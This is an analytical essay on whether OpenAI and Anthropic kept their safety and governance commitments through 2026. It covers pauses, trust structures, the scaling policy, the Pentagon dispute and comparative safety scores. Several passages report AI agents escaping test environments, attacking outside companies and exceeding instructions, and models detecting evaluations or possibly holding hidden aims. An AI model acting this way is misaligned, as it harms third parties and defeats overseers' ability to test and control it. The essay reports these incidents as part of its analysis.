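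OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid delays. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic sold more and lost far less. OpenAI also had to prepare for its own stock market listing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They have an interest in saying so, but stopping work on the best models very likely did set OpenAI back.

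OpenAI's critics think the pauses exposed a failure to prepare. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to specify the safeguards for a critical-level model before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hadn't updated the framework since April 2025, so the company improvised the safeguards for Astra when it needed them. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, but it restarted its largest run that month and still hadn't published the revision when Not For Private Gain released its assessment in September.

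In an earlier dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that the company's safety framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It admitted to Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". This was not clearly a breach, but OpenAI interpreted its own ambiguous rule in its own favor when it had a product ready to launch.

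### What best explains the restraint?

The security incidents best explain when OpenAI paused. It paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September immediately after a smaller escape. But OpenAI doesn't always stop after an incident. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the same series of tests and advised that the tests didn't have to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's mission was the same in June and August, but by August an outside company had been harmed and the harm was widely known.

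There is an innocent explanation for this difference. The staff may not have understood in June how serious the problem was, and a sincere developer that discovers its controls don't work will value caution more. In terms of the rule, the attack raised what OpenAI stood to lose by carrying on (C) and perhaps also the importance it gave to stopping (V). We can't tell from the sequence of events how much each contributed.

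Regulators probably added to the pressure in August. State attorneys general had been investigating OpenAI since at least June, and a coalition that included the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to it on 4 August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the coalition's demands, which included an immediate halt to the kind of testing that had led to the breach until OpenAI could show that it was safe. OpenAI announced its pause in training two weeks later. The states had asked it to stop certain tests, and it went further by also stopping some training. Pressure from regulators explains the September pause less well, because OpenAI acted at once, before anyone outside had made a new demand, though it may still have been thinking of the investigations already under way.

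Commercial risk could explain a good deal too. Another attack on an outside company might have frightened business customers, spoiled the planned share sale and led to lawsuits. A company worried about these risks would stop long enough to fix the problem and then restart quickly, as OpenAI did both times. The shelved model is even easier to explain commercially, since few businesses would want to buy an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had other products to sell, including GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same generation that it launched in October.

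The mission probably has some influence, though it is hard to detect. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety and security committee, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and that nobody had resisted. It had caused other delays by asking for more information. The committee exists because of the nonprofit mission, and these delays seem to have happened without pressure from a public scandal. But Kolter gave few details, so the delays may have been short or convenient for OpenAI.

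The September pause is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor from this period. OpenAI stopped its most important work for 11 days while it was losing ground to Anthropic. The incident was limited and OpenAI said it was under control, so a company that cared only about appearances could have fixed the one error and kept quiet. But OpenAI hasn't always been so forthcoming. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. By late September, OpenAI had good reason to expect that people would find out about this one too.

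The incidents most likely prompted the pauses, and the risk of lawsuits, regulation and lost business made continuing more expensive than stopping. The mission may have made OpenAI stop sooner or make more thorough repairs. A better test of the mission's influence would be a danger that OpenAI discovered itself, that outsiders were unlikely to learn about, and that would take many months to fix while a rival pulled ahead. No known case comes close to meeting those conditions.

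Outsiders may soon find it easier to recognise such a case. On 12 September Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four groups taking part. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavorable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement, particularly since nobody forced OpenAI into it, but argues that it falls short of the access Altman promised.

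The table gives a verdict on each main commitment as of the end of November 2026. The last column shows how much confidence the public evidence justifies in each verdict.

| Commitment | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share research openly (2015) | Kept at first; loosened with notice in 2018, and later partly for competitive reasons | High |
| Put the duty to humanity first (2018) | Too vague to score | High |
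| Minimise conflicts of interest (2018) | Probably not kept; leaders own large stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI | Medium |
| Stop competing with a safety-minded project close to success, and assist it (2018) | Untested; still in the charter but missing from the 2026 principles | High |
| Cap investors' returns (2019) | Withdrawn in 2025, apparently before it had limited anyone's earnings | High |
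| Keep the business under the nonprofit's control (2019) | Kept in law; doubtful in practice since the 2023 crisis | Medium |
| Devote 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 to alignment research over four years | Probably broken; the period ends in July 2027 | Medium |
| Specify safeguards before a model reaches the critical level (2025) | Broken; OpenAI paused some work but wrote the safeguards late | Medium |
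| Give outside evaluators employee-level access (September 2026) | Partly kept so far | Medium |

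## Did Anthropic keep to its mission as it grew?

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, which contains the promise to help a safety-conscious rival. At Anthropic, the founders relied more on rules about who chooses the directors.

When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. OpenAI's directors had no duty to earn profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's have to weigh shareholders' interests along with the public's. His answer probably comforted investors, but it is less reassuring to anyone who hopes the directors would stop the company in an emergency.

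### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" for this goal 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Companies routinely include such warnings in prospectuses, so this one isn't a sign of bad faith.

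Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people without a financial stake some power over how the company pursues its mission. At first the trust could choose one of five directors, and it gained the right to choose more as time passed and the company raised more money. It chose the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

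The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. They also share power with the founders, because the five classes of shares described in the prospectus carry very different rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, staff, investors and the public | One vote per share; 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
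| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

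The single Class F share always has 50.1% of the vote, because its weight adjusts to the number of Class A votes. If Class A holders can cast 1,000 votes, the Class F share counts for about 1,004. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four people can decide most shareholder votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Anthropic justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

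The arrangement ends some time after the number of eligible founders falls below three. According to the news site Libnanews, which read the final prospectus, Anthropic cancels the share once the number has stayed below three for 90 days and a further 450 days have passed. The Los Angeles Times, which read the preliminary version, put the delay at about three years. The trust would then keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. Reuters reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for a buyer to replace the board quickly.

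By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most say. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each founder, including some options. Those shares were worth over $23 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, so each founder would still keep more than $4 billion.

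The Ben & Jerry's case is a reason to check who can change a safeguard before relying on it. Anthropic's trust looks like a good safeguard against outside investors, who can't outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. It is much weaker against the founders, at least if most employees side with them, as OpenAI's employees sided with Altman. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how a dispute between the trust and the founders would go, because there has never been a public one.

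The trustees might also fail to recognise a technical danger. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, made his career in global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience with dangerous products that need testing, but the committee presumably depends on Anthropic's own researchers to tell it what a model can do.

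Because the trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", so the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's public statements were weaker than the promise critics sometimes attribute to it, that it wouldn't push the frontier by releasing models more capable than anyone else's. In March 2023, it said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and would be careful about demonstrating new ones. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back until competitors' public models had nearly caught up. Anthropic lost commercially by waiting, since ChatGPT came out in the meantime and took most of the market.

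But Anthropic hadn't promised to do the same again. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from 2023, describes the company's belief that it couldn't lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models. That spring, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. What came next would have surprised an outsider who had read the company's careful statements but not its plans for investors.

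In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it said outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 on standard tests. Some people on the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic's leaders had privately led them to believe it wouldn't release such a model. If so, they had some reason to feel misled, but a scorer can't count an unpublished assurance and can only record that Anthropic stopped holding back.

By 2026 Anthropic was doing close to the opposite. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic has argued since at least 2023 that safety research needs powerful models. That argument can justify keeping up with competitors, but it less clearly requires getting ahead of them, unless Anthropic also believes it is safer than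 they are.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made its most important specific commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Higher levels required tighter security and stronger protection against misuse. Anthropic promised that if its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could put those safeguards in place, it would pause training until it caught up.

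This pledge had the features a forecaster would want, because it named an action and a trigger and applied even if competitors carried on. But Anthropic ran the tests that would determine whether the trigger had been met, and it could rewrite the policy.

The policy affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company applied the third level's safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protecting a model's files from some of the company's more sophisticated employees. Anthropic may well have been right that this threat was less urgent, but the timing is still bad, since the company loosened a requirement just before having to meet it.

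From October 2024, Anthropic's policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to build an equally dangerous model without adequate protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further and dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

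Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If only careful developers stop, the careless ones decide how the technology develops, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping Anthropic's model training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company also said it couldn't meet some of the security requirements for the most dangerous models without government help.

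Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, told Time the change suggested that safety methods weren't keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

Another objection is that under the new policy, version 3.0, Anthropic has to be well ahead before it will consider pausing, which is when a pause would harm it least. If two developers were close together, neither would pause under a rule like this, however dangerous their models were. Competition is now a sufficient reason for Anthropic to continue, although its 2023 pledge had ruled that out as an excuse.

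Anthropic openly announced and explained the change, and there is no public evidence that a particular model was about to trigger a pause. But the competition was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic was already telling investors how fast it would have to move. It also dropped the pledge less than two months before announcing Mythos, the model it considered too dangerous to release widely. By the standard Schneider and Thomson apply to political parties, Anthropic broke its promise. A more lenient scorer would say that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to sacrifice very much to keep it.

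### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, it refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the department wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

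The talks failed. In February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The government normally uses that label for businesses with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

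In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when an appeals court upheld the other supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it for the department's work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but ruled that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude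 to refuse military tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The court found that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If her colleagues' view stands, the government can shut out a supplier for openly keeping to such restrictions, and other developers will have more to lose by setting them.

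On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

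Anthropic's conduct in this dispute is the best evidence that it will accept losses to keep a promise. It held to specific limits against a powerful customer for nine months, including the weeks before its share sale. It could have ended the dispute at any time by accepting the government's wording. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports the company's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended.

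The claim of billions in losses comes from Anthropic, which was suing over them, and its revenue still more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. The $200 million contract was substantial when Anthropic signed it, since the company had earned only $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, but by late 2026 it was about 1% of a single quarter's revenue. Giving in would also have risked losing employees, since many had joined for the mission and could easily find other jobs.

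The limits were also narrow. Anthropic was willing to work with the military, and the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described much broader restrictions, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. His account doesn't match the two limits Anthropic has defended in public, and he is not a neutral source, but the full terms of the negotiations aren't public.

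### A partial pause and an essay

Anthropic's restraint in August 2026 didn't follow from any pledge. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, said that Anthropic had halted cyber evaluations by outside groups and had paused for several weeks some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The rest of its training continued.

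Anthropic paused, at least in part, six months after it dropped its promise to do so. As with OpenAI's pauses that summer, incidents best explain the timing. Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI that quarter, so even a partial pause was probably unwelcome, but the company hasn't published figures that would show how much it gave up. Neither making a promise nor withdrawing it therefore proves how a company will act.

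On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first whatever others did, and promised the evaluators the same access as employees. Altman then matched that pledge.

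Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic defended the release by saying that the call to slow down concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. It expected developers to be able to train such models soon and considered today's safeguards inadequate for them, but not for Opus 5.5.

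The release was consistent with what Amodei had proposed, so it didn't break a promise, but it shows how little the essay restricted Anthropic in the short term. A call for everyone to slow down can also suit a company that is behind, as Anthropic arguably was in early September, because a slowdown would stop the leader from getting further ahead. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of that month's warnings from AI researchers were marketing ahead of the stock market listings. But Amodei had been warning about these dangers for years, including when Anthropic was ahead, and the evaluator pledge gives outsiders a chance to find things that would embarrass the company.

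### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic's prospectus is probably a better guide to its plans than an essay, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a prospectus. Anthropic warned investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, and that its decisions might conflict with shareholders' financial interests. It also said its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of competitors that don't take similar precautions, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports.

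These warnings protect Anthropic from complaints that it didn't tell shareholders it might slow down, but they don't commit it to slowing down. As thezvi noted, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

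Anthropic has a strong financial reason not to slow down alone. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing for six months, customers might stay with its older models as long as nobody else offered anything better, but they could leave as soon as a competitor did. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described a steady stream of overlapping releases as a normal part of staying at the frontier.

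In the same document, Anthropic described dangers that such a pace would make worse. It said that its models can often detect when they are being tested, which severely limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. Its models also write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with hidden aims could corrupt the work meant to detect those aims. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also admitted new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS that Anthropic wanted investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

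The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes the reasoning in Anthropic's prospectus as a paradox, because the company says that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer, and that more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. Anthropic's original policy for dealing with this problem was to stop until the safeguards had caught up. Stopping now depends on its competitors agreeing to slow down too.

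The first days after the listing didn't test Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed at $97.17 and were trading at about $88 before the market opened the next morning. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to resist business pressure. The journalist Andrew Moran also quotes him as saying that he wanted to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". That standard is stricter than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which since February has made a pause in development depend on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

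### Did the mission hold or give way?

Anthropic's defenders can say that the company kept to its mission whenever it was directly tested. It refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted the consequences. It restricted Mythos when it could have sold it widely, and it interrupted some of its training after the July disclosures. Before selling shares to the public, its founders made sure investors couldn't take control, and they had already promised to give away most of their wealth. On this view, dropping the pledge to pause was an honest correction, because Anthropic had learned, and publicly acknowledged, that one developer can't slow an industry by itself.

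Anthropic's critics can reply that it didn't keep its promises when doing so would have meant falling behind. It stopped holding back its best models once it had a chance of leading. It dropped the pledge to pause when several competitors were close, and it called for a slowdown but wouldn't begin one alone. They can add that it restricted Mythos when it believed it was ahead, and that it could afford to lose the Pentagon's business.

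Each side is mostly right about its own examples, because the examples involve different kinds of sacrifice. Anthropic lost sales when it refused the Pentagon but could keep building better models, whereas pausing its training would have risked falling behind its competitors. In the rule V + C > G + W, the Pentagon dispute mainly raised G, the money at stake. A long pause would also involve W, the value of winning for humanity's sake, because Anthropic has said since 2023 that it needs to be at the frontier to do any good.

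The pattern is consistent with both sincere founders who believe they have to stay in the race and founders who like to keep their promises but won't risk the company for them. To tell these apart, we would need to see what Anthropic does when it is behind or only slightly ahead and finds a danger that would take many months to fix. The August pause came closest to this test because Anthropic was under pressure from OpenAI, but it was short and covered only part of the training. Until there is a better test, an outsider has good reason to trust Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its models, and much less reason to expect it to slow down if its competitors don't.

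These are the verdicts on Anthropic's main commitments as of late November 2026:

| Commitment | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit (company purpose) | Too vague to score | High |
| Let a trust without a financial stake choose most directors (2023) | Kept; founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust | Medium |
| Avoid speeding up AI capabilities (2023) | A stated wish, not a promise; Anthropic now competes for the lead | High |
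| Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Withdrawn in February 2026, with no known case in which it had forced a pause | High |
| Apply stronger safeguards to more dangerous models (2023) | Kept in 2025, after Anthropic had narrowed the security standard | Medium |
| Refuse to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance | Kept so far, despite the Pentagon's blacklisting | High on the refusal; low on actual military use, which outsiders can't see |
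| Give outside evaluators employee-level access (September 2026) | Too recent to score | High |
| Slow down if the rest of the industry does (September 2026) | Untested | High |

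## Do developers with a public-benefit structure behave differently from those without?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal structures meant to serve the public, so we can only tell whether such a structure makes a difference by comparing them with developers that don't have one. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon build AI models inside ordinary companies, and in July 2023 they made the same written promises to the White House as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

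### Sixteen companies and the same eight promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the signatories had done by the end of 2024. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting models from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do.

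The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behavior. A company got a point for a question only if its own published documents, not news reports or leaks, showed that the answer was yes.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. That agreement is fairly weak, since two people scoring by coin toss would agree half the time, and it is well below the 93% that political scientists reached when judging party pledges. Wang and colleagues partly blame the wording of the commitments, because it is hard to say what counts as having "protected children".

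The average score was 52% in the published version and 53% in the detailed table. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest, averaging 17%, on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. (The detailed table gives an average of 23% because Palantir has full marks there but none in the text.) Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, but half of them got the points by default because they made no models that produce either. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Leaving those four questions out for every company lowers the overall average to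 47%.

### Sorting the scores by legal form

Three of the 16 companies had some kind of public-benefit structure when they signed. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI's business was a capped-profit company legally bound to its parent nonprofit's mission. Inflection, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi, described itself as a PBC, though its legal form is less well documented than those of the other two.

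| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection | 66.7% |
| The other 13 companies | 50.3% |
| The other four that signed in July 2023 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft) | 70.8% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | 81.7% |
| Inflection only | 36.7% |
| The nine ordinary companies outside the Frontier Model Forum | 41.1% |

The three public-benefit companies scored about 16 points higher on average than the others. Of the 560 possible groups of three among the 16 companies, 60 have an average at least as high. So if legal form had nothing to do with the scores, a gap this large would still appear about one time in nine.

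The size of the gap also depends on how we classify individual companies. If OpenAI doesn't count because it wasn't yet a PBC, the gap shrinks to 6 points. If Inflection was an ordinary company, the gap doubles to 32 points. Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, so Inflection's low score may reflect that loss more than its legal form.

All three public-benefit companies signed in July 2023, and companies that signed then averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The three scored slightly lower than the other July signatories (66.7% against 70.8%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better. The White House presumably also approached the leading developers first.

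Scores differ even more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The researchers awarded some points for sharing information largely because a company belonged to the Forum, but this can't account for a gap of 34 points, which is equivalent to ten questions. The members are also the richest developers and the closest to the frontier, and they have more staff to run tests and report on them.

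Among Forum members, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 11 points higher than the four ordinary companies. Outside the Forum, Inflection scored slightly lower than the nine ordinary companies. Most of the 11-point lead comes from two questions on which only OpenAI and Anthropic scored. They earned those points by having agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models, and by testing for every danger the commitments listed. Without these two questions, their lead over the other members shrinks to less than 5 points.

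A defender of public-benefit structures could fairly reply that these are two of the most important questions on the list, since letting a government examine a model before release matters more than publishing a list of its intended uses. But OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from Google and Amazon in that advanced AI is nearly their whole business. And only Google and Inflection scored on whether a company gave its trust and safety staff real authority.

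### Publishing a policy and following it

A high score in this study means that a company published evidence that it did what it promised. A company that guards its models well but doesn't describe how would score zero on security. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish this evidence, and some had good reasons not to.

The opposite error is also possible, because a company can publish a policy and apply it badly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined the same commitments after a year. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks developers' safety work, thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, they had promised to reward people who found flaws, but the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded ways of tricking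 a model into helping with misuse, and OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Yet six months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on this commitment. The companies may have improved their programmes by then, or the scoring may have been generous.

Transformer also relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI full marks for testing because they checked whether published testing covered the right dangers, not whether the testers had enough time, and they knew this was a limitation of their method. They also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

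This matters for comparing legal forms because a company with a public mission has extra reasons to advertise its good behavior. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers do the same. Such a page is useful, but it also makes it easier for scorers to find evidence that earns the company points.

Finally, every company in the study had signed, so the scores can't show whether signing changed anyone's conduct.

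### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies whether or not they have signed any commitments. Its summer edition, published in July, graded nine developers in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven researchers and governance experts based the grades on public material and the companies' survey answers.

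| Developer | Legal form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with an independent trust | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Fourth place |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary companies | Fifth and sixth place |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation | F (0.65) |
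| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | F, last place |

The scores for the top three come from eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and those for xAI and DeepSeek from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

The two developers with a public-benefit structure, Anthropic and OpenAI, took the top two places. If legal form were irrelevant, that would happen by chance one time in 36. But they are also two of the three Western developers that have led the field for years. Among those three, they would both rank above Google DeepMind by chance one time in three. OpenAI's score is also closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's.

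The index also partly measures company structure, whose effect on behavior we want to test. The experts' briefing material for the previous edition included a page on each company's structure and mandate, which describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements at length but DeepSeek's only as "For-profit company". If the experts gave credit for having a trust or a nonprofit parent, some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead over the rest comes from their structure rather than their behavior.

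Whether a company answered the survey probably affected its ranking too. According to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story carried by NDTV, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, and all four ranked in the bottom five. Not responding may reflect how seriously a company takes safety, but it also left the experts with less to give credit for. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit a developer whose models anyone can download and modify. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its choice of questions isn't neutral, although outsiders set the grades.

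Developers' grades changed between editions even though their legal forms did not. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth and Meta sixth in the previous edition. By July 2026, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. No developer got an A in any area in July, and the experts thought that all nine were failing to prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

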